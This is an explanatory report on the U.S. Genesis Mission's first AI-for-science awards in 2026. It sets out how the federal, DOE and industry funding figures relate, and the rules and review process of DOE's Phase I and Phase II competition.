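# The Genesis Mission's first awards: the U.S. programme to fund AI for science, July 2026

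## What the Genesis Mission is and what was announced in July 2026

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump began it by executive order in November 2025, and the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) runs it from day to day. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. On 22 July 2026, DOE selected the first 278 research projects for funding from the mission's open competition. The same day, the White House announced that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the wider effort.

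Three officials appear throughout this report. Michael Kratsios is the President's science adviser and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Chris Wright is Secretary of Energy. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's Under Secretary for Science, is also the department's director for the mission, according to its web page for the programme, *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

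### The department and its laboratories

DOE is one of the government's main sponsors of basic science. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026), which DOE's Office of Science funds, describes the office as the country's largest single supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. The department and its laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. DOE still maintains the nuclear arsenal through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

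The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, with facilities that few universities could afford or safely operate. These include the test reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, a research reactor at Oak Ridge and the Joint Genome Institute at Lawrence Berkeley, according to DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. Several laboratories also operate supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use.

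The case for basing an AI programme at the laboratories rests largely on their decades of measurements and simulation results. Much of this data is in forms that a computer cannot readily learn from. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that the mission would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to put it in order (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). He argued that AI could then move beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering.

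### Models, agents and workflows

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. A chatbot's model learns mostly from text, while a scientific model may learn from protein structures or reactor sensor readings. A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that researchers then adapt to many narrower tasks.

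Two other kinds of model recur in the Department of Energy's plans, and officials explained both to applicants in the slides *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a simulation that takes a lot of computing time. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system, such as a fusion device, on which engineers can test a change before making it on the real one.

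An AI agent is a model with a goal and access to tools. The model picks a step, such as running a simulation, and software carries it out and returns the result. The model uses the result to pick the next step, and this repeats until the agent reaches the goal or a person stops it.

A scientific workflow is the chain of steps from a question to a result. To find a new alloy, researchers might choose a candidate, simulate its properties, make a sample, measure it and decide what to try next. Researchers can use AI at any of these steps. For instance, a surrogate model could replace the simulation, and an agent could propose the next candidate.

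DOE chose the 278 projects to develop workflows of this kind. Funding whole workflows matters because a large speedup at one step does not carry over to the entire project. Gil told the committee that AI models already bring accelerations of "100x, 1,000x, 10,000x" over traditional systems. Suppose a project spends half its time on simulation and half on bench work, and a surrogate model makes the simulation a thousand times faster. The whole project then runs not quite twice as fast, and any further gain has to come from the bench work.

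Since autumn 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) has written "Super Intelligence (SI)" in official documents where it used to write "AI". This can confuse readers because the term usually means a system that far surpasses people at nearly everything. DOE uses it as a new label for the same programme. In September its web page still described a mission to "harness AI for breakthroughs", and by December DOE had replaced "AI" with the new term and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

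### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register four days later as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it he compared the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order's central instruction is to build a shared computing system called the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy (DOE) now also calls the Genesis Mission Platform. The system is meant to combine supercomputers, secure cloud services, scientific datasets, foundation models, AI agents, and tools for software-directed experiments.

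The President's science adviser provides "general leadership" of the mission and coordinates the other agencies. The Energy Secretary carries out the mission within DOE and may name a political appointee to oversee daily operations. Because authority is split, sources differ on who is in charge. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the White House as leading the mission, while Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes a DOE-led effort under Gil.

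Trump set a series of deadlines, all but one of which ran from the date of signature:

- Within 60 days, the Energy Secretary had to propose at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance. The science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies.
- Within 90 days, DOE had to identify the computing resources available to the mission, and within 120 days a first set of data and models.
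- Within 240 days, it had to review which federal laboratories could run experiments with robots under AI direction.
- Within 270 days, that is by 21 August 2026, it had to try to show the Platform working on at least one challenge.

The Energy Secretary must also report to the President every year on the Platform, on research results and on partnerships with companies.

The order did not fund these instructions. Only Congress can appropriate money, meaning grant public funds by law for a stated purpose and year, and the phrase "subject to available appropriations" recurs throughout the order. DOE therefore had to start with funds it already had or could expect.

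Trump also set no target for scientific productivity in the order. He wrote of dramatically faster discovery and of multiplying the return on public investment in research. The promise to double something within a decade comes from DOE's press releases, and officials have since worded it in several ways. DOE has mostly written of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering. Kratsios spoke in February 2026 of doubling the pace of discovery, and the White House in July of doubling the country's research and development output. These goals differ, because output can double through higher spending alone, without any rise in productivity, which is the yield from each dollar or hour of work. The announcements included no baseline or measure of progress, so the aim is better read as an ambition than as a target that could be used to audit the programme.

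### From the first awards to the call for applications

On 10 December 2025, 16 days after the order, DOE announced the first funding, more than $320 million in awards in four parts (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). The American Science Cloud is to host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium is to build the models. Fourteen projects deal with robotics and automated laboratories, and another 37 awards pay for preparing data and developing models. Zhang reported $40 million for the cloud, across four laboratories, and $30 million to Argonne National Laboratory for the consortium.

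DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the mission existed, and Zhang judged the package to be a mix of new initiatives and work already planned or under way. Part of the funding came from the July 2025 tax and spending law, which gave DOE $150 million for AI models in science and engineering, mainly to clean and prepare data.

Later that December DOE signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). By March 2026 it had 51 collaborators, according to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026).

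On 12 February 2026 DOE published its list of 26 challenges, six more than the order required. For each, it briefly described the problem, how AI might help, why DOE is well placed to act and what the country would gain. The subjects include fusion power, the electricity grid, critical minerals, quantum algorithms and particle physics. Many of the challenges concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security, for example tracing radioactive material to its source.

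The Department of Energy (DOE) set more precise goals for some challenges than for others. For nuclear power, officials want to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. For the grid, DOE's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) sets a goal of making planning decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by up to 10 percent. Cleaning up old nuclear sites involves an estimated liability of $540 billion and some 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks, but the goal for AI is only a "significant" reduction of the liability. The fusion entry has no numerical goal. When a challenge has no such goal, it may be impossible to tell how much a relevant project has advanced it.

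DOE opened the competition on 17 March 2026. Its *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply for either a small nine-month project or a larger three-year one. DOE's slides show that the topics included 17 of the 26 challenges on the February list, along with four general technical needs such as cybersecurity. NNSA kept the security-focused challenges for a separate process.

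### The summit of 22 July 2026

The results came out at the first Genesis Mission Summit, held in a Washington hotel on the 240th day after the order. Kratsios and Wright gave the opening remarks and Gil gave the technical keynote, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026). Kratsios also testified before the House Science Committee that day and told its members about the $5 billion, MeriTalk reported. He had published a report on reforming federal science the day before, and much of the press covered it together with the summit.

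DOE's list of 278 projects was one of three separate announcements that involved money or resources. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, and 342 institutions are taking part. The largest project is to receive $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy. The projects were selected for award negotiations and had not yet received grants. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), DOE reserved the right to cancel negotiations and withdraw a selection for any reason. On 8 October, DOE announced further awards for 12 large projects and six small ones in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which put the first-year total at 297.

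The White House announced commitments of more than $5 billion, which Kratsios presented along with an expanded list of 18 challenges. A commitment here is an agency's statement that it will contribute money, data or facilities to the mission, and some of the money was for a fiscal year that Congress had not yet funded. Several of the challenges carry over from DOE's February list, including the grid, microelectronics and autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. Others involve agencies that had played little part in the mission. For example, the health department is to contribute data on childhood cancers, and NASA is to work with DOE on more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft. Under the order's timetable, the expanded list was due by about the end of February, so it came out roughly five months late.

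The Department of Energy (2026) also announced that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and other organisations contribute, had pledged more than $800 million in support. That figure combines direct funding with computing credits, access to AI models and staff expertise. Google, for instance, pledged $40 million in AI tokens (units of model use) and cloud credits, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

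DOE is funding the 278 projects from its own budget. Gil put the total at over $250 million, about a twentieth of the White House's $5 billion figure. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, confused the two amounts, and Skinner (2026) mistakenly wrote of "278 awards sharing up to $5 billion".

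## How to add up the money

The dollar figures for the Genesis Mission fall into three groups: commitments by federal agencies, awards from the Department of Energy's (DOE) own competition, and pledges from companies and other partners. DOE's awards are probably part of the White House's $5 billion, so adding the two may count the same money twice. The partner pledges are separate, since the White House described the $5 billion as federal commitments. In July 2026 agencies already had some of the federal money in their budgets, but the rest depended on budgets that Congress had yet to pass. Much of what the partners pledged was computing time and access to AI models, not cash.

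### Appropriations, obligations, commitments and in-kind pledges

Federal research money normally moves in three steps. Congress first appropriates it. The agency then obligates it by signing a grant or contract that legally binds the government to pay. The government pays as the recipient does the work, sometimes over several years. The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. On the day of the July summit, about ten weeks of fiscal 2026 remained, and Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2027. DOE's 278 projects were between appropriation and obligation that day, because DOE had selected them for negotiation but had not yet signed the awards.

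In July, officials used "commitment" loosely, to cover grants that agencies had already made, competitions that were still open, and fiscal 2027 spending that depended on Congress.

An in-kind pledge is a promise of goods or services, such as computer time or the work of a company's engineers, instead of cash. Its dollar value is an estimate, often based on the giver's own prices.

### The $5 billion from federal agencies

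The White House said agencies would contribute "research awards, funding opportunities, specialized scientific datasets, and research facilities". It did not break down the $5 billion by agency or say over what period they would spend it. Several agencies published their own figures that week. The table below combines the amounts that AIP and Skinner reported with those in UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), written for a network of universities and companies that do research together.

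| Agency | Amount | Period | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | over $200 million | fiscal 2026 | "on track" to commit |
| Department of Defense | over $1.3 billion | fiscal 2027 | dependent on Congress |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | over $1.2 billion | fiscal 2026 and 2027 | partly obligated, partly planned |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), remotely programmable laboratories | $400 million | four years | awards announced |
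| NSF, data infrastructure | $83 million | not given | awards announced |
| NSF, datasets for AI | up to $100 million | proposals due November 2026 | planned |
| NASA | over $100 million | "next few years" | estimate |
| DOE, the 278 projects | over $250 million | nine months to three years | selected for negotiation |
| Sum | about $3.6 billion | | |

The sum is only approximate, because most of the entries are minimums, one is a maximum, and they cover periods of one to four years. Neither the $3.6 billion nor the $5 billion is an annual budget.

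Only a small part of this money was secure in July. Roughly $500 million appears to come from budgets Congress had already passed: the Defense Department's share for 2026, NSF's data awards and most of the DOE projects. About $1.5 billion was for later: the Defense Department's 2027 money, NSF's dataset programme and NASA's contribution. The remaining $1.6 billion, from NIH and NSF's laboratory awards, covers current and future years, but the published accounts do not split it by year.

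Some of the money may not be new either. UIDP describes the NIH funding as "aligned with" the six challenges NIH has taken on, a wording that could cover grants NIH would have made anyway. The Defense Department's $1.5 billion is hard to assess because so little of it has a named purpose. Skinner gives a budget for one project, a biosecurity computing system called DB-FORGE, which is to receive $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027, together about an eighth of the department's total.

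About $1.4 billion of the White House total remains unaccounted for. Neither the White House nor AIP, UIDP or Skinner itemised it. The departments of Transportation, the Interior, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs promised data or technical work, and the White House may have put a dollar value on such contributions.

Another candidate is DOE's own budget for fiscal 2027. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. (UIDP put the request for the mission at $1 billion.) Adding the $1.2 billion brings the sum to about $4.8 billion, and the $320 million or more that DOE awarded in December 2025 would take it just past $5 billion. This is a guess, and other combinations would fit about as well. If it is right, about a quarter of the $5 billion was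 a request that both chambers of Congress have since rejected.

The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes a partnership with Japan whose $1 billion would also nearly fill the gap. This is a less likely explanation, because the White House promised separate announcements about international partners.

Congress had provided far less, about $300 million according to UIDP in July. UIDP also reported concern among congressional staff that agencies would take the rest from existing programmes. By 23 November Congress had not passed fiscal 2027 appropriations for the mission, Wilkinson reported. DOE was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, less than 40 percent of the $1.2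 billion request.

### What DOE has awarded

The figures for the Department of Energy's own competition seem at first not to add up. The department offered $293.76 million in its March call for applications. In July, Gil put the 278 projects at over $250 million. In October, the department announced 12 large projects worth $159 million, along with six small ones. The awards therefore come to more than $410 million, from a fund of less than $294 million.

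The likely explanation is that the $293.76 million has to cover only the first part of each three-year project. The Department of Energy (DOE) told applicants that this money came from current and earlier fiscal years, and that money for later years would depend on future appropriations. The award sizes support this explanation. DOE set a range of $500,000 to $750,000 for a nine-month Phase I project and $6 million to $15 million for a three-year Phase II project. Yet the call's listing gives $5 million as the largest award, which is one year's share of a $15 million project.

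Gil's July figure, by contrast, seems to include money for all three years. The largest of the 278 projects is Prometheus, a $60 million nuclear energy project that Penn State, one of its partners, called the first Phase II award. If the other 277 were all Phase I projects, they could receive at most $208 million in total. Adding one year of Prometheus money, about $20 million, brings that to only $228 million, less than Gil's total. If the full $60 million is counted instead, the other 277 would share about $190 million, an average of $686,000 each, which is within DOE's range.

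The next table shows what happens if DOE pays for the large projects in three equal yearly parts. The July figures are minimums, because Gil said only that the total was "over" $250 million.

| Awards | Full value | First-year cost | Left for later budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 small projects, July | $190 million | $190 million | none |
| Prometheus, July | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
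| 12 large projects, October | $159 million | $53 million | $106 million |
| Six small projects, October | $3 million to $4.5 million | $3 million to $4.5 million | none |
| Sum | about $413 million | about $267 million | $146 million |

The first-year cost fits within the $293.76 million, and would still fit, at about $285 million, if every small project received the full $750,000. The calculation assumes equal yearly parts, and DOE may have drawn on other money for the October awards, which it announced eight days into fiscal 2027. DOE counts 297 projects, but the two announcements add up to 296, so one project may be missing from the table.

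On these assumptions, about $146 million, roughly a third of the full value, depends on Congress. Over two years, that is $73 million a year, or 16 percent of the Senate committee's proposed ceiling. DOE could probably afford to finish the large projects it has already chosen even on a budget well below its request.

Expanding the programme would cost much more. The small teams can apply for Phase II funding until 17 December 2026. Suppose 28 of them, about a tenth, win awards of $13.25 million, the average for the 12 large projects announced in October. Those awards would cost about $370 million over three years, or $124 million a year. Together with the existing large projects, they would take up about 42 percent of the Senate ceiling. That excludes the second competition that the Department of Energy has planned for fiscal 2027 and the computing system that all the teams are supposed to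 share.

DOE has announced several other sums that do not belong in this account. On the day of the October awards, it announced $96 million for 67 early-career scientists and $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds at national laboratories, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The 2025 tax and spending law gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million for AI, AIP reported, but none of that agency's offices issued the call.

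### What companies have pledged

Partners had pledged at least $800 million by July, but the Department of Energy did not say how much of that was cash. Google's $40 million in tokens and cloud credits was entirely in kind.

The total grew quickly. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The amounts for each company come from Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*:

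- NVIDIA: $1 billion
- AMD: $500 million
- OpenAI: $200 million
- Anthropic and Google: $150 million each
- AMP and Emerald AI: $100 million each
- Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron: $50 million each

Two chipmakers, NVIDIA and AMD, account for more than 60 percent of the total. NVIDIA's pledge runs over five years, or about $200 million a year if spread evenly. Amazon pledged "up to" $50 million in cloud credits, so the final amount could be lower.

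The July and October totals overlap. They add up to $3.2 billion, but in late November Wilkinson put all industry commitments at $2.5 billion. At least $700 million of the July pledges must therefore be counted in the October figure too, unless companies withdrew some pledges. Google's pledge rose from $40 million in July to $150 million in October, and the larger figure probably includes the smaller one. If the totals overlap in this way, partners added about $1.7 billion after July.

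The $2.5 billion in pledges will buy less than the same sum in appropriations would, because a dollar of credit is worth less to a research team than a dollar of grant money. A team can use credits to run a model or a simulation, but not to pay a graduate student or buy laboratory supplies. Some credits may also go unused. Providing the credits may cost a company much less than their stated value, particularly if it prices them at its normal rates and has spare computing capacity. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, describes companies as contributing "in hopes of gaining future revenue". The pledges are still useful, since computing is a large expense in AI research.

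The $2.4 billion announced in October was part of a package of more than $6 billion for American science from agencies, companies, universities and philanthropies. Edwards lists other items in the package that are not pledges to the Genesis Mission Consortium, including $1 billion for scientific computing and training in Georgia. Adding the $6 billion to July's $5 billion would therefore overstate the mission's funding, and adding the company pledges as well would count them twice.

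### How $5 billion came to be spread over 278 projects

The two announcements of 22 July made it easy to confuse the $5 billion with the money for the 278 projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) gave the number of projects and the size of the largest, but no total. The White House gave a total of $5 billion and, in the same release, quoted Wright on "the 278 projects selected today". Nothing in either document showed that the $5 billion was not the total for those projects.

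Stan and Skinner connected the two figures, but other reporters did not. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* gives the $293 million from the call as the available research funding. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports the 278 projects and the $5 billion without saying that the $5 billion pays for the projects.

The choice of total makes a large difference to the average award:

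| Total used | Projects | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, the White House figure | 278 | $18 million |
| $293.76 million, the whole call | 278 | $1.06 million |
| $250 million, Gil's minimum | 278 | $900,000 |
| $190 million, Gil's minimum without Prometheus | 277 | $686,000 |

An average of $18 million is doubtful because it exceeds the $15 million that DOE envisioned for even a large three-year project. Using $293.76 million gives a more plausible average, but that is the amount DOE had available, not the amount it awarded in July. Gil's figure is the best basis for an average, though Prometheus alone accounts for almost a quarter of it. The most useful estimate for a typical team is therefore about $690,000 for nine months of work.

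## What a team had to propose

A team competing for a typical award of about $690,000 had to choose one narrow problem from a long list, explain how AI would change the way researchers work on it, and find a partner from a different kind of institution. The Department of Energy (DOE) set these terms in its call for applications of 17 March 2026, which is about 145 pages long. Small teams had just over six weeks to apply, and DOE amended the call three times during that time.

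### Topics and focus areas

DOE divided the call into 21 topics, each a broad problem such as fusion energy, and divided the topics into 99 focus areas. Teams could apply to work on a focus area, such as wall materials that can survive next to the hot fuel in a fusion reactor. Microelectronics had ten focus areas, while data centres and particle accelerators had two each.

Teams had to propose very different work depending on the focus area. Under advanced manufacturing, DOE wanted AI agents that could work with automated chemistry laboratories to find new processes and catalysts for making bulk chemicals. Under particle physics, it wanted faster analysis for the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), which studies neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. The goals included publishing measurements sooner and making the experiment more sensitive to neutrinos from exploding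 stars. A university physicist partnered with a national laboratory could apply to do this work without involving a company.

Applicants for work on the electricity grid faced more conditions. One focus area was for an AI model of the whole power system or an AI assistant that helps engineers use planning software. Each team needed a utility, grid operator or similar organisation that could supply real data, and had to devote at least a fifth of its effort to a demonstration. DOE also required every nuclear energy team to have a partner from the nuclear sector with real operating data. A team without such a partner in March had only weeks to find one.

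### Phase I and Phase II

In Phase I, a small team builds a working research workflow that uses AI and measures whether the AI improves it. The result is meant to show whether the idea deserves more money. In Phase II, a larger team develops an approach that already shows promise. DOE expected most of the 2026 awards to be for Phase I.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test whether AI improves a research workflow | Develop an approach that already shows promise |
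| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Budget | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Focus areas | One | One main area, others optional |
| Required partners | From at least two of three categories | At least one national laboratory and one company |
| Evidence needed to apply | A research plan and measures of success | Early results showing that AI helps |
| 2026 deadline | 1 May | 19 May |

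A team could skip Phase I if it believed it had already met the Phase I goals. Phase I teams can apply later for a larger Phase II award, but DOE expects to choose only a small fraction of them. They must apply by 17 December, before any team reaches its six-month review. DOE had hoped that projects would start on 1 July but did not announce its selections until 22 July, so teams will have less than five months of work to draw on when they apply.

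DOE derived the Phase II budget from the Phase I budget. It envisioned a Phase II project at three to five times the Phase I level of effort per year, for three years. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Convert the nine-month budget to a yearly rate by multiplying it by 12/9. The minimum of $500,000 becomes about $667,000 a year, and the maximum of $750,000 becomes $1 million a year.
2. Multiply the lower rate by three and the higher rate by five, which gives $2 million and $5 million a year.
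3. Multiply both by three years, which gives $6 million and $15 million.

The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the right results but omits the multipliers in the second step, so $500,000 times 12/9 appears to equal $2 million. The original call was more confusing because in most places it described Phase II as three to five times the Phase I award, without the words "per year". Read literally, that meant $1.5 million to $3.75 million in total, a quarter of what DOE intended. DOE gave the correct range in its press release the same day and added the missing words to the call in April.

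The Department of Energy also said in April that it would accept budgets outside this range when appropriate, which allowed for the $60 million Prometheus project. Its listing on Grants.gov, the federal site for grant applications, gives the maximum award as $16 million, not $5 million. That removes one reason to think the $293.76 million covers only the first year of each large project.

### What counts as an AI advantage

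DOE wanted every project to work towards an "AI advantage", but it never formally defined the term, even in the call's long glossary. In context, it means that AI makes a research task faster or better than it would be without AI. DOE came closest to a definition when it listed the results that could count as success in Phase I:

- better predictions or more scientific insight from well-prepared data
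- a closer link between data and experiments, to test hypotheses
- new models, with an analysis of how much they speed up discovery
- measurements of how performance improves with more data or computing power
- better or faster experiments, for example through automation
- any other measure that the team proposes

For the last item, applicants had about half a page to propose the measures that DOE would use at the six-month review. DOE preferred numerical measures. Some flexibility makes sense, because a good measure for neutrino research would be useless for the grid, but it also makes projects hard to compare.

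Some of the listed results would not by themselves show that AI is better than existing methods. For example, a model's accuracy could rise steadily with more data and still be lower than a conventional simulation's. DOE partly addressed this by asking applicants to explain why AI was more promising than other solutions. That explanation is a prediction, so a team would still need to run the conventional method too to show that AI did better.

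### Who could be on a team

DOE sorted partners into three categories: national laboratories and DOE user facilities (large research facilities open to outside scientists); companies; and universities, nonprofits and others. A Phase I team, including its lead institution, needed partners from at least two categories. Two universities, for example, could not apply without a partner from another category.

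A Phase II team needed both a laboratory (or user facility) and a company. DOE strongly encouraged these teams to include a university but did not require it.

DOE did not explain the partner rules in detail, but it urged teams to combine the laboratories' data and facilities with expertise from industry and universities. It also treated stronger partnerships as a possible reason to select a project. Requiring a company in Phase II may also make it more likely that someone will use the results outside the laboratory.

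Partners did not have to receive DOE money, provided they made a real intellectual contribution. Applicants without the right contacts could ask the Genesis Mission Consortium to help them find partners and did not have to join it. DOE also banned partners from requiring any team member to stay out of other applications as a condition of their help. The ban matters most in Phase II, because every team needs a partner from the same small group of laboratories and facilities.

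An institution could lead only one application per focus area, counting both phases together, but it could be a partner on any number. If two groups at a university both wanted to lead a project on fusion wall materials, the university had to choose between them. Campuses of a state university system generally counted as separate institutions if they had separate federal registration numbers.

Each scientist could lead only one application in total, but could hold other senior roles on any number of applications. DOE gave no reason for either limit. The limits probably helped keep the volume of applications manageable and spread the awards more widely.

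The lead scientist also needed a permanent or indefinitely renewable job, which ruled out visiting faculty and researchers on fixed-term contracts. There was no citizenship requirement. Foreign institutions could join a team but not lead it, and an applicant who wanted to fund one had to show that no potential American partner had the same skills.

### Who had to share the costs

Companies had to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of their own research, and at least 50 percent for demonstrations and commercial applications. In the call, DOE cited the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as the basis for these rates. The usual argument for such rules is that companies can profit from the results, especially when a technology is close to market.

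The Department of Energy explained in an April webinar that the 20 percent cost-share rule applied only to companies, while the 50 percent rule applied to all types of institution. A company doing $100,000 of research had to pay at least $20,000. A team running a $100,000 demonstration had to find at least $50,000 from non-federal sources, even if a university did the work. The partners could decide how to divide that cost.

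Contributions could include cash, staff time and donated equipment. They could not come from other federal awards or from a company's "independent research and development" funds, which federal contractors may be able to recover through their government contracts. A company that took no DOE money did not have to share research costs.

DOE also envisioned that a team's companies would together receive up to about 20 percent of the requested budget, or about $150,000 of a $750,000 project. DOE gave no reason for this guideline, but it keeps most of the money for laboratories and universities.

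Companies could lead projects, but a company that followed the guideline would have to leave about 80 percent of the money to its partners. This may be one reason companies lead only 19 of the 278 projects. However, DOE worded the 20 percent figure as an expectation and allowed individual focus areas to set different guidance.

### Agreements instead of grants

DOE chose to fund the teams through "other transaction" agreements instead of ordinary grants. Grant recipients must follow detailed federal rules on which costs they can charge and how they account for them. Other transaction agreements are free of many standard rules and let teams negotiate the accounting rules with DOE, which may suit companies that rarely work with the government.

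DOE offered two types of agreement. Under a milestone agreement, it pays only when a team completes an agreed step. Under a cost-reimbursement agreement, it repays the team's costs much as it would under a grant. Milestone payments protect the government if a project stalls, but the team has to cover the cost of each step first, which is likely to be harder for a start-up than for a large company.

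To start projects quickly, DOE prepared standard "fast-track" agreements for teams to sign without negotiation. A team could ask for changes, but this would delay its award. DOE planned to sign a single agreement with each team's lead institution, which would have to settle any disputes with its partners, so it advised teams to agree on intellectual property in advance. Climate Solutions Law (2026), a law firm's website, also advised applicants to work out how they would divide intellectual property and manage data. DOE posted revised sample agreements on 20 July, more than two months after the application deadlines and two days before it announced the selections.

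National laboratories are an exception, because DOE pays them through their existing contracts. When a laboratory leads a project, DOE may ask another partner to sign the other transaction agreement. Other recipients still face some familiar conditions. DOE checks applicants for undue foreign influence, and products based on inventions from the projects must generally be made substantially in the United States.

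### The amendments of April 2026

DOE first amended the call on 10 April, adding instructions on what Phase II applicants should submit. Applicants already knew their deadlines. They now had three weeks to send a letter of intent, which DOE strongly encouraged, and 39 days to complete the full application.

The same amendment closed 12 focus areas to Phase II applications for 2026. All 12 belonged to DOE's Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. They included both focus areas on data centres, so a team with a data-centre cooling project could apply only for Phase I, even if it was ready for a large award. DOE also reduced the total to 98 focus areas by removing one on isotope production, because the programme responsible for it had no money in the call.

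On 17 April, DOE reversed its advice on how partners should apply. It had asked each institution on a team to file its own application, with the same project description but a separate budget. It now "very strongly" encouraged a single application from the lead institution, which would pass money on to its partners. Teams that followed the new advice had 11 days before the original deadline to collect their partners' budgets and disclosure forms. DOE still accepted the old format without penalty.

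On 20 April, DOE extended the Phase I deadline from 28 April to 1 May. One published version of the amendment mistakenly gave the date as 5 May, and DOE was still correcting this on 27 April. The Phase II deadline did not change.

Phase I applicants had 45 days to apply. Organisations new to federal funding had less time for the proposal, because DOE advised them to allow at least four weeks for registration. The technical description was limited to five pages, which made the schedule more manageable. But DOE would not tell applicants whether an idea fitted a focus area, because it wanted to treat everyone equally.

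### Which applicants had an advantage

The short deadline favoured groups that already had partners, data and a working model, especially in Phase II, where applicants needed early results. Phase I's nine months left little time to collect new data, and applicants in the fluid-flow topic had to confirm that they could access their data within 30 days.

National laboratories were in a strong position because Phase II teams needed a laboratory or a user facility, and laboratories did not have to share research costs. DOE expected laboratories to lead most of the work in two focus areas, one on manufacturing energy materials and the other on catalysts. Universities with laboratory contacts also had a fairly easy route into Phase I, because in many focus areas they could apply without a company or cost sharing. Companies had more reason to join as partners than to lead.

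Climate Solutions Law described the call as focused on "deployment-ready solutions, not exploratory research". That fits the grid and nuclear topics, where DOE wanted demonstrations and real operating data. It is less accurate for particle physics or quantum algorithms, and for Phase I, which is meant to test whether an approach works at all.

### How an application could fail before review

DOE sent an application to expert reviewers only if the applicant was eligible, the documents were complete and the team met all mandatory requirements. The project also had to fit the aims of the call and not duplicate work already in DOE's programmes. A team made up only of universities could fail this initial check even if its science was good.

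DOE could also decline without review any application that was late or exceeded an institution's limit. If a university sent two applications for the same focus area, DOE would normally count only the later one, so two research groups that failed to coordinate could lose one of their applications. If a Phase II team missed the deadline for its letter of intent, DOE could hold its application until fiscal 2027.

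Every participating institution had to provide a signed letter of commitment, but DOE did not allow letters of recommendation. Appendices uploaded to the wrong part of the form would be left out of the application, and reviewers would not consider technical material beyond the fifth page. Applicants had to disclose any use of AI in preparing their proposals, except to edit their own drafts. DOE warned that submitting a machine-generated project description could count as research misconduct.

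## How 278 projects were chosen

Experts reviewed the applications for the Department of Energy (DOE), but a DOE official made the final choice and could also weigh the department's priorities. DOE officials say more than 5,000 applications came in, which means about one in 18 succeeded. The department has published the names and titles of the winning projects but not the reviewers' ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the choice followed the experts' advice.

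### What the reviewers assessed

Applications that passed the initial check for eligibility and completeness went to merit review, in which experts judge the quality of a proposal. In its call for applications, the Department of Energy set five criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. scientific or technical merit and impact
2. approach, methods and feasibility
3. the team, its resources and its management
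4. commercial potential, for applied projects only
5. budget and cost-effectiveness

DOE gave the order but no weights, so it is unclear how much more the first criterion counted than the last.

Under the first criterion, reviewers asked different questions about fundamental and applied research. For a fundamental project, they considered how original the idea was, how it might change its field and how well it would achieve an AI advantage. For an applied project, they considered how close the technology was to practical use and whether the work would improve on the best existing technology, for example in cost or safety. They asked both sets of questions about projects that spanned both kinds of research.

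The questions for applied research do not mention AI advantage. A grid or nuclear team could in principle do well by promising a cheaper or safer system, even if AI contributed only part of the gain. The focus areas limited this risk, because each application had to fit one and DOE had written them around AI.

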